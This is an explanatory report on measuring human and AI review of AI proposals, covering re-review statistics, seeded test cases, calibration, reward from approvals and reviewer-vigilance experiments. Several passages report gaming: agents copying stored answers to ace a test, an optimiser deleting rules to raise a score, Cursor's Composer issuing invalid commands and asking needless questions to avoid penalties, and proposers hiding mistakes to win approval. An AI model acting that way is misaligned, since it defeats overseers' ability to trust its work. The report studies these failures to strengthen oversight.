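Suppose reviewers block 50 of 1,000 AI proposals and approve the rest, and an investigation finds that 40 of the blocks were right. Counting every block as an AI error gives an error rate of 5%, and counting only the correct blocks gives 4%. Both figures leave out the bad proposals that reviewers approved.

To estimate how many of the 950 approvals were bad, the organisation picks 95 at random for blind re-review. The second reviewers find 5 bad ones. Each re-reviewed approval represents ten, so the estimate for all 950 is 50 bad approvals.

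| | Proposals | Checked | Bad among those checked | Estimated bad in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 50 | 50 | 40 | 40 |
| Approved | 950 | 95 | 5 | 50 |
| All | 1,000 | 145 | 45 | 90 |

The AI's error rate is therefore about 9%. The formula for the reviewers' catch rate is

catch rate = *B* / (*B* + *N* × *x*/*n*)

where *B* is the number of correct blocks, *N* the number of approvals, *n* the number of approvals re-reviewed and *x* the number of bad ones found. Here it is 40/(40 + 950 × 5/95), or 44%. Without the correction, the checked cases alone would suggest that reviewers had caught 40 of 45 bad proposals, or 89%.

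The correction also lowers the estimated rate of false vetoes, from 10% (10 of 100 good proposals among the checked cases) to 1.1% (10 of about 910 among all 1,000). Contrary to what the uncorrected figures suggest, these reviewers miss more than half of the bad proposals but rarely block a good one.

### How much depends on five findings

The estimate of 50 bad approvals is based on only 5 cases. The table shows how the results would differ if the second reviewers had found more or fewer.

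| Bad approvals found in 95 | Estimated bad approvals | AI error rate | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4% | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 5% | 80% |
| 2 | 20 | 6% | 67% |
| 5 | 50 | 9% | 44% |
| 8 | 80 | 12% | 33% |

Chance alone can produce differences of this size. With 5 bad cases in a sample of 95, the 95% confidence interval for the share of bad approvals runs from 1.7% to 11.9%. That range corresponds to about 16 to 113 bad approvals, an AI error rate of 5.6% to 15.3%, and a catch rate of 26% to 71%. This is strong evidence that the AI's error rate is above 5%, but the sample is too small to establish whether reviewers catch a quarter of the bad proposals or most of them.

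Cronin and Vickers found the same weakness in medical studies. After correction, one study reported that a test for cervical cancer detected 100% of cases. The study had found no missed cases among the participants it verified, and one missed case would have lowered the figure to 70%. In a simulation of 5,000 people, only 10% of whom had the definitive test, the corrected results were about as precise as those from a study of 100 people who all had it.

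Re-reviewing more approvals gives a more precise estimate of the catch rate but takes longer. If 380 re-reviews found 20 bad approvals, the catch rate would lie between about 34% and 56%. At six minutes each, the re-reviews would take 38 hours instead of 9.5.

### Making the second judgement count

The 95 approvals have to be a random sample. If the organisation re-reviews only approvals that customers complained about, it will find a higher share of bad ones than among the rest. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* similarly explains that, for medical tests, the simple correction works if the test result alone determines who gets verified, but not if doctors also consider other information about the patient.

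An organisation can re-review a larger share of the approvals it considers risky, as long as it weights the results. If it checks one in two approvals in a group, each bad approval it finds there counts as 2. If it checks one in twenty, each counts as 20. If the proposals went through several automated checkers first, the organisation can make a separate estimate for each combination of their verdicts. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes this method for patients given three screening tests. Each combination then contains fewer findings, which makes the problem of small numbers worse.

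Blinding is easiest when the second reviewer can decide the case from scratch, for example by reading a scan. If the proposal is a finished piece of work, such as a draft contract, the reviewer has to see it. The organisation can still hide the AI's confidence and the first reviewer's decision, and mix blocked drafts with approved ones so that the second reviewer cannot guess that decision. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026) similarly recommends validating automated tools for searching AI logs with raters who cannot see the tool's output, several raters for subjective questions, and a sample of the cases the tool did not flag.

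Second reviewers also make mistakes. If they recognise 90% of bad proposals but wrongly condemn 2% of good ones, nearly 2 of the 5 findings are probably false alarms, since about 90 of the 95 approvals are good. Allowing for both kinds of mistake lowers the estimate from 50 bad approvals to 35 and raises the catch rate from 44% to 53%. Having a third person examine only the 5 findings takes little work and helps guard against false alarms.

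### Seeded test cases

Re-reviewing a random sample of approvals finds few bad ones because bad approvals are rare. Seeded test cases avoid this problem because the organisation decides how many bad proposals to plant. If reviewers catch 60 of 100 seeded cases, their catch rate on cases of that kind is between about 50% and 70%.

Airports have long tested screeners with threat image projection, software that inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener presses the alarm button, the system immediately reveals that the threat was fake, and the screener inspects the bag again without it. If the screener does nothing, the system records a miss. In the European Union, screeners who catch too few of these images must take extra training.

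Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million projected threats shown to 728 screeners at one airport over four years. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in screeners' scores that reflects real differences between them rather than luck. About 100 projected threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, provided the images were hard enough that screeners missed more than a tenth on average.

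A reliability of 0.7 is enough for a first indication, but decisions about individual people require at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9. Reaching 0.9 would take nearly 400 images by the standard formula that Buser and colleagues tested. A reviewer who sees 80 AI proposals a day, 3% of them seeded, would need about two months of work to see 100 seeded cases and eight months to see 400. Seeded cases are therefore better for measuring a team than for ranking its members.

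The scores also predicted how well screeners did in covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. This is good evidence that catching fake threats measures a skill that matters for catching real ones. Earlier research had found a modest correlation in one set of data and none in another.

Seeded cases can still give a misleading catch rate, for example if they look fake. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners to rate 600 projected images. The screeners judged that 34% contained a visual flaw or an implausible scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. This was true of 65% of images with loose items in a tray but only 8% of those with a bag. If screeners learn to look for the flaws, their scores will rise without any improvement in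 security.

Planting bad cases also changes the task, because people are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. A reviewer whose queue contains 3% seeded cases may be more alert than one who sees a bad proposal once a month. That is useful if the seeding continues, but a catch rate measured during a two-week trial may not last once the seeding stops. The type of projection that Buser and colleagues studied records only hits and misses, so an organisation using it would have to measure false vetoes separately.

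Test results can be incomplete or unreliable. GAO, the US government's audit office, reported in 2016 that some airports had not sent their projected-threat results to the national database, partly because of incompatible software. According to GAO, the Transportation Security Administration also found that the pass rates from one of its covert testing programmes were unreliable.

AI pipelines add the risk that a system finds the list of seeded cases. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a contract analysis test in which AI agents copied stored answers they found in their working folders. They scored 47 out of 47, compared with 68% without access to the files. One case revealed the copying because its official answer mistakenly treated a full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal violation, which no honest analysis would have done. Wahi now plants impossible cases so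 that a perfect score triggers an investigation.

### Agreement beyond chance

Organisations often check their reviewers by giving two people the same cases and counting how often they agree. When most proposals are good, this number is high whether or not anyone is paying attention. Suppose two reviewers each approve 95 of the same 100 proposals. If each blocked five at random, they would still agree on about 90.5% of cases. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

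kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two reviewers agree on 92 cases, kappa is (0.92 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905), or 0.16, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Gwet's AC1, which defines chance agreement differently, is 0.91 for the same decisions. With results this far apart, it is better to look at the counts. Both reviewers approved 91 proposals. Of the 9 that at least one reviewer blocked, both blocked 1 and only one reviewer blocked the other 8.

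In Im's study, two annotators agreed on only 65% of verdicts about policy compliance. They met to clarify the standard and judged the conversations again. Agreement rose to 74%, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, stayed at 0.306. Both annotators had become more willing to answer "compliant", which raised the agreement expected by chance.

The two annotators, Im and a colleague, could see the policy, the conversation and every change the agent had made to the company's data, but not the verdicts of any automated evaluator. They were not fully independent of the research, but withholding the verdicts still made a fair test of the evaluators possible. They found 11 conversations in which the agent had made a change it should not have made, such as cancelling a reservation against policy. An AI judge that read the transcripts had passed all 11. That judge gave the same verdict 98.2%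 of the time when it assessed a conversation twice, so its consistency was not evidence of accuracy. If the annotators had seen its verdicts first, they might have passed some of the 11 too.

### When the log reverses the decision

Software can store the wrong decision even when the reviewer made the right one. Wahi built AI agents that review contracts and scored them against the decisions of human reviewers. The program that loaded those decisions searched each record for a particular piece of text and, if it was missing, labelled the clause as compliant, even if the reviewer had explained in a comment that the clause broke the rules.

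One agreement lacked tax clauses that the law required. The AI agent correctly reported this, but the stored label was "compliant", so the agent lost points. A second program then rewrote the agent's instructions to improve its score. It deleted the rules about tax clauses, which raised the score but made the agent's work worse.

An approval log can contain the same mistake if the software stores only vetoes and counts everything else as approved, including proposals that timed out or that nobody opened. The log should record those proposals as having no decision. Comparing a sample of stored labels with the reviewers' written comments would have exposed the fault in Wahi's data, which is another reason to record comments.

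### Reviewer success as a measured quantity

Companies often plan an AI deployment as if every case sent to a person came back correct. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, propose that they either measure how often reviewers succeed or state their assumption openly. In their method, the reliability of the whole system is

*k* × *a* + (1 − *k*) × *h*

where *k* is the share of cases the AI handles alone, *a* is the share of those it gets right, and *h* is the share of reviewed cases that end with the right result. This last number is not the catch rate, because it includes cases where the AI was right and the reviewer left its answer alone.

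Suppose the AI handles 70% of cases alone and gets 80% of them right, reviewers handle the rest, and the company wants 80% of all results to be right. The AI's correct decisions make up 56% of all cases, so perfect reviewers would bring the total to 86%. To meet the target, reviewers must get at least (0.80 − 0.56)/0.30, or 80%, of their cases right. Chatrath and colleagues call this the break-even rate, and a company can compare it with its reviewers' actual success rate.

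The company must also allow for chance. If blind checks find that reviewers got 42 of 50 cases right (84%), the system seems to meet its target, at 81.2%. But the lower end of the one-sided 95% confidence interval for the reviewers is 73%, which would put the system at 77.9%. The company would need more evidence before claiming to have met its target. As with the catch rate, the company must measure success on the kind of cases that reach reviewers, which are often harder than average.

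Chatrath and colleagues tried the method on 750 questions about patient records, with 16 AI systems that stated their confidence in each answer. On their own, GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Sonnet 5 was right 72.5%. To reach 76% reliability, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 needed it for 29.6%, because Sonnet 5's confidence better indicated which answers were wrong. The analysis replayed saved AI answers and assumed how well reviewers would do, so a hospital would have to replace that assumption with measurements of its own clinicians.

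## Using the log to calibrate and train the proposer

An organisation can use logged decisions to train a proposer and correct its stated confidence. Both uses need labels that show whether a proposal was right, but an approval may show only that nobody objected.

### Checking confidence against the log

To check calibration, an organisation sorts logged proposals into bins by stated confidence, then compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of proposals in that bin that were right.

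Suppose one bin holds 500 refund proposals with an average stated confidence of 95%. Reviewers approved 475 and blocked 25. If every approval counts as right and every block as wrong, measured accuracy is 95% and the system looks perfectly calibrated.

Second reviewers then judge a random 95 of the 475 approvals, and all 25 blocks, blind. They find 10 bad approvals in the sample, which suggests about 50 among all the approvals, and they agree that 20 of the blocked proposals were bad. That puts the total at about 70 bad proposals out of 500, so about 86% were right, nine points below the stated confidence of 95%. Because the sample is small, the true share of right proposals could be between about 78% and 91%, but 95% is very unlikely.

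The raw approvals hid this overconfidence because the first reviewers caught only 20 of about 70 bad proposals. The log would be even more misleading if reviewers relied on the confidence shown on the screen. If they approved 95% of the proposals marked 95% and 70% of those marked 70% without reading any of them, any system would look calibrated.

With blind labels, the organisation can fit a correction. Platt scaling, named after the computer scientist John Platt, uses an S-shaped curve:

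corrected confidence = 1/(1 + e^(−(*A* × *s* + *B*)))

Here *s* is the log-odds of the stated confidence, ln(confidence/(1 − confidence)), and *A* and *B* are the numbers that best fit the labels. If *B* is 0, an *A* of about 0.62 lowers 95% to 86%, and it also lowers 99% to 94% and 75% to 66%.

Isotonic regression assumes only that accuracy never falls as stated confidence rises. If proposals at 80% confidence were right 84% of the time and those at 90% were right only 80% of the time, the method gives both groups the same figure, between 80% and 84%. It is more flexible than Platt scaling but needs more labels, because it can fit chance variation in the data. Neither method makes the AI's confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

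The organisation should test the correction on later cases, for example by fitting it to labels from January to March and checking it on those from April. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested small language models on ten kinds of changed data, such as new topics and reworded options. Extra training and a one-parameter version of Platt scaling cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 29 percentage points to 9, which is still as large as the gap in the refund example.

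### A threshold with a guarantee

An organisation may want to automate every case above some level of confidence and be sure that people would agree with, say, 90% of the results. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, show how to choose the threshold for AI judges that predict which of two texts people will prefer. They want a threshold *λ* for which

P(judge agrees with people, given confidence of at least *λ*) ≥ 1 − *α*

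where *α* is the disagreement the organisation will tolerate. An unlucky set of labels could still produce a bad threshold, so the guarantee holds with probability 1 − *δ*. The procedure has four steps:

1. People label a random sample of cases, and the judge gives a verdict and a confidence for each.
2. Starting from a very strict threshold, such as 0.999, the organisation counts the cases that qualify and the verdicts that people disagree with.
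3. It calculates an upper bound on the true disagreement rate, which the true rate exceeds with probability of at most *δ*.
4. If the bound is no higher than *α*, it lowers the threshold and repeats the test. At the first failure it stops and uses the last threshold that passed.

Suppose *α* and *δ* are both 10%. At a threshold of 0.95, 100 cases qualify and people disagree with 5 verdicts. The upper bound is about 9%, so the threshold passes. At the next threshold, 0.90, 200 cases qualify and people disagree with 16. The observed rate is 8%, but the upper bound is about 11%, so the organisation goes back to 0.95.

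The upper bound makes a large difference. On a set of summaries with a 90% agreement target, Jung and colleagues split the data at random 1,000 times, using 500 human labels for calibration each time. A rule that used GPT-4's observed disagreement rate met the target in 47.5% of the splits, and one that took GPT-4's own confidence at face value met it in 42.0%. The full procedure met it in 90.8% but gave a verdict on only 55.7% of the cases. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) repeated the comparison on four datasets with an 85% target. On two of them, taking GPT-4's confidence at face value never met the target.

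The judge can decide more cases when its confidence better separates right verdicts from wrong ones. Jung and colleagues prompt the model with examples of different annotators' choices, have it predict each annotator's verdict, and average the predictions. For GPT-4 on one dataset, this cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 22 points to under 10. They also save money by using a cheap model first and passing doubtful cases to stronger ones. If no model is confident enough, the system gives no verdict, and in an approval pipeline the case would go to a person.

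The procedure guarantees agreement with the labels, whatever their quality. If the labels are rubber-stamped approvals, the AI will reliably agree with decisions that no one properly checked. The guarantee also applies only to average agreement, so it can hold even if agreement is 95% on routine cases and 60% on a few unusual ones.

It also assumes that the labelled cases and the future ones are independent draws from the same population. When Jung and colleagues calibrated the threshold on answers from some chatbots and tested it on answers from others, it still met every target in more than 90% of runs. The change was mild, since all the answers came from the same website.

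Saeed and colleagues ran harsher tests, with a limit of 10% errors among the cases the AI decided. With thresholds from a similar procedure, the error rate exceeded this limit in 3 to 5 of 27 tests when they used a risk score trained on several warning signs, and in 5 to 15 when they used the model's highest probability as its confidence. They note that no guarantee is possible for a change the system has not seen before.

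A simple alarm that compared the recent mix of AI verdicts with the usual mix detected 95% to 99% of changes in how often each answer was correct. Alarms based on confidence had missed these changes. If a system suddenly recommends far more refunds than usual, the organisation should collect new labels before trusting its old threshold. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) adds a web search before an unsure judge hands a case to a person, but its guarantee still assumes that the population has not changed.

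### Many automated labels and a few human ones

Sometimes the organisation needs only an overall error rate. Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, estimates it from a large number of AI labels and a small random sample of human ones. With 1 for a good proposal and 0 for a bad one, the formula in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) amounts to

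corrected share = AI's share − average of (AI label − human label)

Suppose an AI judge marks 92% of 10,000 refund proposals as good. People judge a random sample of 200 blind and mark 172 as good, while the AI marked 184 of the same 200 as good. The AI overcounts by 12 in 200, or 6 percentage points, so the corrected share is 86%.

The 200 human labels alone would also give 86%, but with a margin of error of 4.8 points. Adding the AI labels reduces the margin to 3.9 points if the AI and the people disagreed on 16 of the 200 proposals. Reaching 3.9 points with human labels alone would take about 310 of them. The AI labels no longer reduce the margin if the AI and the people disagree on more than about 25 of the 200, because estimating the correction then adds more uncertainty than the extra labels remove.

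*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) provides software for such corrections, which requires at least 15 human labels. Arawjo warns against skipping the correction because the AI and the people usually agree. In simulations that compared AI systems using raw AI scores, false findings were most common when agreement was "almost perfect", and this held for many measures of agreement. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) found that keeping an AI's full probabilities, instead of only its verdict, can make corrected estimates more precise, which is a reason to log the probabilities.

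The correction can go wrong when the share of good proposals changes. Suppose an AI judge accepts 90% of good proposals and 30% of bad ones. If half the proposals are good when people label the sample, the judge accepts 60% of them, so the correction subtracts 10 points. If 90% are good later, the judge accepts 84%, and subtracting 10 points gives 74%, which is further from the true share than the uncorrected 84%.

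Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend an older formula for this situation:

corrected share = (AI's share − *w*)/(*r* − *w*)

where *r* is the share of good proposals that the AI accepts and *w* is the share of bad ones that it accepts. It gives (0.84 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30), or 90%, which is correct. The formula still fails if *r* or *w* changes, for example because the proposer's mistakes become harder to spot.

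Adding AI labels to human labels does not always make an estimate more precise. Lee and colleagues tested seven AI judges on people's choices between chatbot answers, and none was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to be more precise than one based on the same number of human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier set of comparisons.

### Corrections as demonstrations

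An edit gives the proposer more information than a veto does. If a reviewer changes a £240 refund to £200, the log contains both a wrong answer and the right one. Robotics researchers have long trained machines on corrections like this.

A robot that only copies recordings of an expert does badly once it makes a mistake, because the expert never got into that situation and so never showed how to recover. In 2011 Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell proposed DAgger ("dataset aggregation") to solve this. The robot acts, an expert labels the situations it reaches with the right action, and the robot trains on all the labels so far. Repeating this teaches it to recover from its own mistakes.

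DAgger needs an expert label for every situation, which is a lot of work. In HG-DAgger, a later variant, a person watches and takes over only when the robot gets into trouble, and the robot learns from what the person does. This is close to an approval pipeline in which reviewers edit bad proposals and let the rest through. Expert Intervention Learning, a method from 2020, also treats the absence of an intervention as a sign that the robot was doing well enough. That assumption is reasonable when the person has a hand on the steering wheel, but if a reviewer has stopped reading, every bad proposal they let through becomes a training example of good work.

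### Accept and reject signals as reward

Code completion produces far more labels than most approval steps. The editor suggests code, and the programmer accepts it with the Tab key or keeps typing. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes how the software company Cursor trains on these responses. Its completion model, Tab, handles over 400 million requests a day.

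Cursor uses reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn a higher average reward. In a simplified version of its reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for a suggestion is

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

so the model does best by making a suggestion only when *p* is above 25%. The method needs responses to the current model's suggestions, because old logs do not show how people would react to new ones. Cursor therefore releases a new version and collects data on it within about two hours.

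The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative to the old model, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. The model mostly cut suggestions that programmers would have rejected, which saves their attention but does not show that the accepted code was better.

Rejections are hard to interpret too. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, an open reproduction of Cursor's method, counts a suggestion as rejected if the programmer does not press Tab within 10 seconds. Good code can therefore be counted as rejected because the programmer looked away to read a message.

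In a study of 21 programmers, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, found that a model using only the logged data predicted whether a programmer would accept a suggestion with 62% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 84% when the model was also given unlogged information about what the programmer was doing at the time, such as thinking or checking documentation.

### Predicting what a user will permit

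Past approvals can also train an assistant that answers permission requests for a user. Wu, Yang and colleagues, in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, surveyed about 200 people on which personal data an AI agent could share in imagined tasks, such as booking a flight. Their system predicts a person's new decisions from their past choices, the choices of similar people, and facts such as age and attitude to privacy.

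| Past queries from this user | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 66.9% |
| 1–4 | 77.7% |
| 4–16 (full history) | 85.1% |

A few past decisions therefore add 10.8 percentage points. With no history (the first row), the system did worse than a program that always answered "allow" would have done, since people allowed sharing in 69% of the decisions. With the full history, the system was right 94.4% of the time on the quarter of requests where it was most confident. But across all requests, it would still have shared 15% of the data that people wanted to withhold.

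The test was probably easier than real use, because it included only answers of "always share" or "never share" and left out people's less settled choices. An accurate prediction may also repeat a user's mistake. When the agent presented unnecessary data as necessary, people agreed to share it 78.2% of the time. An assistant trained on those answers would learn to share data the task doesn't need, and the user would no longer see the requests.

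### When approvals become the next labels

A proposer rewarded for each approval learns to produce whatever reviewers approve. It can get approval by doing better work or by making mistakes that are harder to see.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 proposals are bad, and reviewers approve 882 of the 900 good ones. They catch 60 of the bad proposals when the mistakes are plain, but only 20 when they are buried in a long explanation. If training's only effect is to bury the mistakes, approvals rise from 922 to 962 and the number of bad proposals approved doubles from 40 to 80. If the organisation then recalibrates the proposer on raw approvals, its average confidence rises to about 96%, although only 90% of its proposals are good. A rule that sends low-confidence proposals to a person would then send fewer of them.

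Training favours any habit that goes with approval, so a proposer can learn to win approval without intending to deceive. Mozannar and colleagues showed how this could happen in code completion. They trained a model to predict acceptance, then used it to score pieces of correct solutions to 164 programming problems, from the first token (a word or part of one) up to the whole solution. When the model's input already included some of the solution, the piece it scored highest was often very short, and in at least 40 problems it was a single token. A short piece is more likely to be acceptable, but it saves the programmer little work.

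GitHub's *The road to better completions* describes a similar problem with Copilot, its coding assistant. GitHub originally optimised Copilot for acceptance, then realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. An early attempt to train a new model with reinforcement learning had the opposite problem, filling the code with unnecessary comments.

Cursor had this problem with Composer, its coding agent, which it trains on users' responses. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that the company at first discarded examples in which Composer issued an invalid command. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because those failures were then not penalized. Later it began asking unnecessary questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it had not written.

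Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such tricks harder to get away with, because they are trying to get work done and complain when it goes wrong. This is plausible for code that fails within minutes, but much less so for a refund or a medical finding, where the reviewer may never learn that the approval was a mistake.

### Safeguards

The best protection is blind re-review of a random sample that never enters training. The organisation should repeat this review after each major update, because the proposer may then make different mistakes.

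The review tool can also collect better labels from the start. In *DOCUEVAL*, Zhang, Lu and Zhu (2025) describe a tool that makes reviewers finish their own assessment of a document before they see the AI's, then logs their comments on the differences as feedback. This should reduce anchoring, but it loses most of the time the AI could save. They demonstrated the tool on one research paper and did not measure its effect.

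Rewards can depend on what happens after approval. GitHub now also counts how many accepted characters programmers keep. Its newer model raised that number by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%, but GitHub changed the model's training in several ways at once, so these gains can't be attributed to the new measure alone. Cursor tracks whether Composer's edits stay in the code. In a live comparison, an updated Composer produced 2.28% more lasting edits and 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

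Failures need to count even when they produce no usable proposal. Cursor stopped the deliberately broken commands by including them as negative examples. It discovered the unnecessary questions by monitoring how often Composer edited code, and it changed the reward when that rate fell. An approval rate alone might not have revealed either problem. Cursor also runs a fixed set of tests on each new version before release, which guards against sudden declines in the skills they cover.

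If an AI judge supplies the training labels, people should check it on the kind of work it will label. *EARS* (2026) describes a loop in which a judge is tuned on human labels until its accuracy passes a threshold such as 80%, then selects training data for the next version of an agent. At 80% accuracy, one label in five is wrong, and the agent may learn the judge's mistakes.

Shen (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?*, shows how a careful check of an AI judge can still miss a weakness. The task was to combine two programmers' conflicting changes to the same code. Shen compared the judge's decisions with human labels on 292 solutions from traditional software tools, and the judge accepted none of the 111 bad ones. The judge then graded solutions written by language models. Five of these failed a simple automated check for well-formed code, but the judge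 had accepted four of the five. Where a program can test a requirement directly, its result is a better label than an AI's opinion or a hurried approval.

Finally, the system must keep showing people some proposals that it predicts they will reject, because it gets no labels for those it hides. Mozannar and colleagues calculated that Copilot could have hidden a quarter of its suggestions, and that programmers had rejected about 95% of that quarter. Showing a small random share of these suggestions would take some of programmers' attention but keep the labels up to date.

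## Experiments on reviewers checking a single AI

In August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment that used seeded test cases to measure how often people catch dangerous commands from a coding agent.

### A dangerous command among ordinary ones

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment where an AI agent asked permission to run commands. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so nothing dangerous ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the vendor was measuring.

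They blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Automatic mode's classifier, an AI model that checks each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a person approved, and that people blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. The other figures in the table are calculated from these.

| | Person blocked | Person approved | Total |
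|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Adding a human veto to the classifier would therefore have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943, or from 89.0% to 89.6%. People caught about 5% of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed (95% confidence interval roughly 2% to 11%), compared with nearly 15% of the 937 that it blocked. The commands that the classifier missed were also harder for people to spot. If the two had missed commands independently, people would have caught about 16 of the 116, and chance alone would rarely reduce that to 6. A company that measured its reviewers on all 1,053 commands would expect them to catch more than twice as many of the classifier's misses as they did.

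Suppose one command in 10,000 is dangerous and each prompt takes five seconds to review. At these catch rates, reviewers working alone would stop one dangerous command for every 74,000 prompts, or about 100 hours of reviewing. Reviewers working behind the classifier would stop one for every 1.75 million prompts, or about 2,400 hours.

People also blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands as a session went on, about 17% of those that came early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Anthropic does not say whether it chose the moment of the swap at random. If it didn't, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

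Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these results to support making automatic mode the default. The test also gave people little reason to be careful. The code was not theirs, a bad approval would have had no consequences for them, and some may have assumed, correctly, that no command could do harm. A developer connected to a live customer database has more at stake. But people who know that someone is evaluating them may take more care than usual.

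The planted commands were all clearly dangerous, the kind the classifier is designed to stop. A human reviewer might help more when a command looks harmless but is wrong for the project, such as deleting a folder that only the user knows is the last copy. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems, which the experiment did not test.

The comparison also gives no false-veto rate for either the people or the classifier. A checker that blocked 89% of all commands at random would have matched the classifier's score. The classifier is clearly not doing that, since one customer sees a refusal in only about 10% of sessions. These weaknesses are unlikely to explain a sixfold difference in catch rates. The estimate of what people add behind the classifier is less reliable because it depends on six catches.

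### Why people miss rare faults

Each tester saw one dangerous command among many ordinary ones. People searching images miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner reported it in *Nature* in 2005. Their volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images that resembled baggage X-rays. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when 1% of the images did.

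Professionals show the same effect. In 2013 Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe compared how radiologists read the same mammograms in two settings. The radiologists missed 12% of the cancers in a test set where half the cases were cancers, and 30% when the researchers mixed the cases into ordinary screening work, where cancer is rare.

People who seldom find anything tend to stop looking sooner. They also demand stronger evidence before they report a target, and up to a point this is rational. A reviewer who wants to keep the total cost of mistakes low should block a proposal if

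evidence ratio > (1 − *b*)/*b* × (cost of a false veto)/(cost of an escape)

where *b* is the share of proposals that are bad. The evidence ratio is how many times more likely the reviewer would be to see this evidence if the proposal were bad than if it were good. If both mistakes cost the same, any ratio above 1 justifies a block when half the proposals are bad. When 1% are bad, the ratio has to be above 99.

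A reviewer might catch 84% of bad proposals and wrongly block 16% of good ones when half of all proposals are bad. In the standard signal-detection model, if 1% are bad, the best policy for the same reviewer catches only about 10% of them, even though the reviewer's eyesight, skill and motivation are unchanged. Out of 10,000 proposals, that policy lets 90 bad ones through and wrongly blocks about 5 good ones. Blocking as readily as before would let 16 bad ones through and wrongly block about 1,570 good ones.

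But if an escape is 99 times as bad as a false veto, the reviewer at 1% should block as readily as the one at 50%. Radiologists know that a missed cancer is far worse than an unnecessary follow-up, yet they still missed a larger share of cancers when cancer was rare.

These experiments used images, so the figures may not carry over to permission prompts, which are text. The testers' decline does fit the pattern, since a person who has seen 50 harmless prompts has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless. But fatigue and habit would produce the same decline, and Anthropic's data cannot separate these causes.

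### Doctors and a failing AI

Dangerous commands were rare in Anthropic's test, but people also accept bad advice when it is common. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), 48 people classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI. Eighteen were final-year medical students, 19 were doctors in training and 11 were experienced doctors. They learned beforehand that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation.

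The researchers had scripted the advice. It was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the second ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last ten, the sound and the picture also came from different recordings, which was another sign of a fault.

Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before they listened. The other half had to listen and commit to an answer first, and could revise it after seeing the AI's. Psychologists call this second arrangement cognitive forcing, and Schlicker and colleagues predicted that it would help people reject wrong advice.

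In the first ten recordings, the AI made one mistake, so copying it would have made the participants right 90% of the time. They were right 81% of the time, so they must have rejected between 10% and 21% of its correct answers. In the last ten recordings, the AI was always wrong. The participants' accuracy fell to 58%, which means they accepted 42% of its wrong answers.

Cognitive forcing did not help. On the last ten recordings, people who had answered first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. With 24 people in each group, the size of this difference is uncertain, but it was in the opposite direction to the prediction. The unaided answers of people who answered first were about as accurate at the end as at the beginning, and from the second set of recordings onwards they were more accurate than the final answers participants gave with the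 AI's help.

Schlicker and colleagues suggest that participants doubted themselves before they doubted the AI. Their confidence in their unaided answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI, which fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale. Afterwards, 6 of the 48 participants mentioned that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 reported a decline when asked directly whether it had changed.

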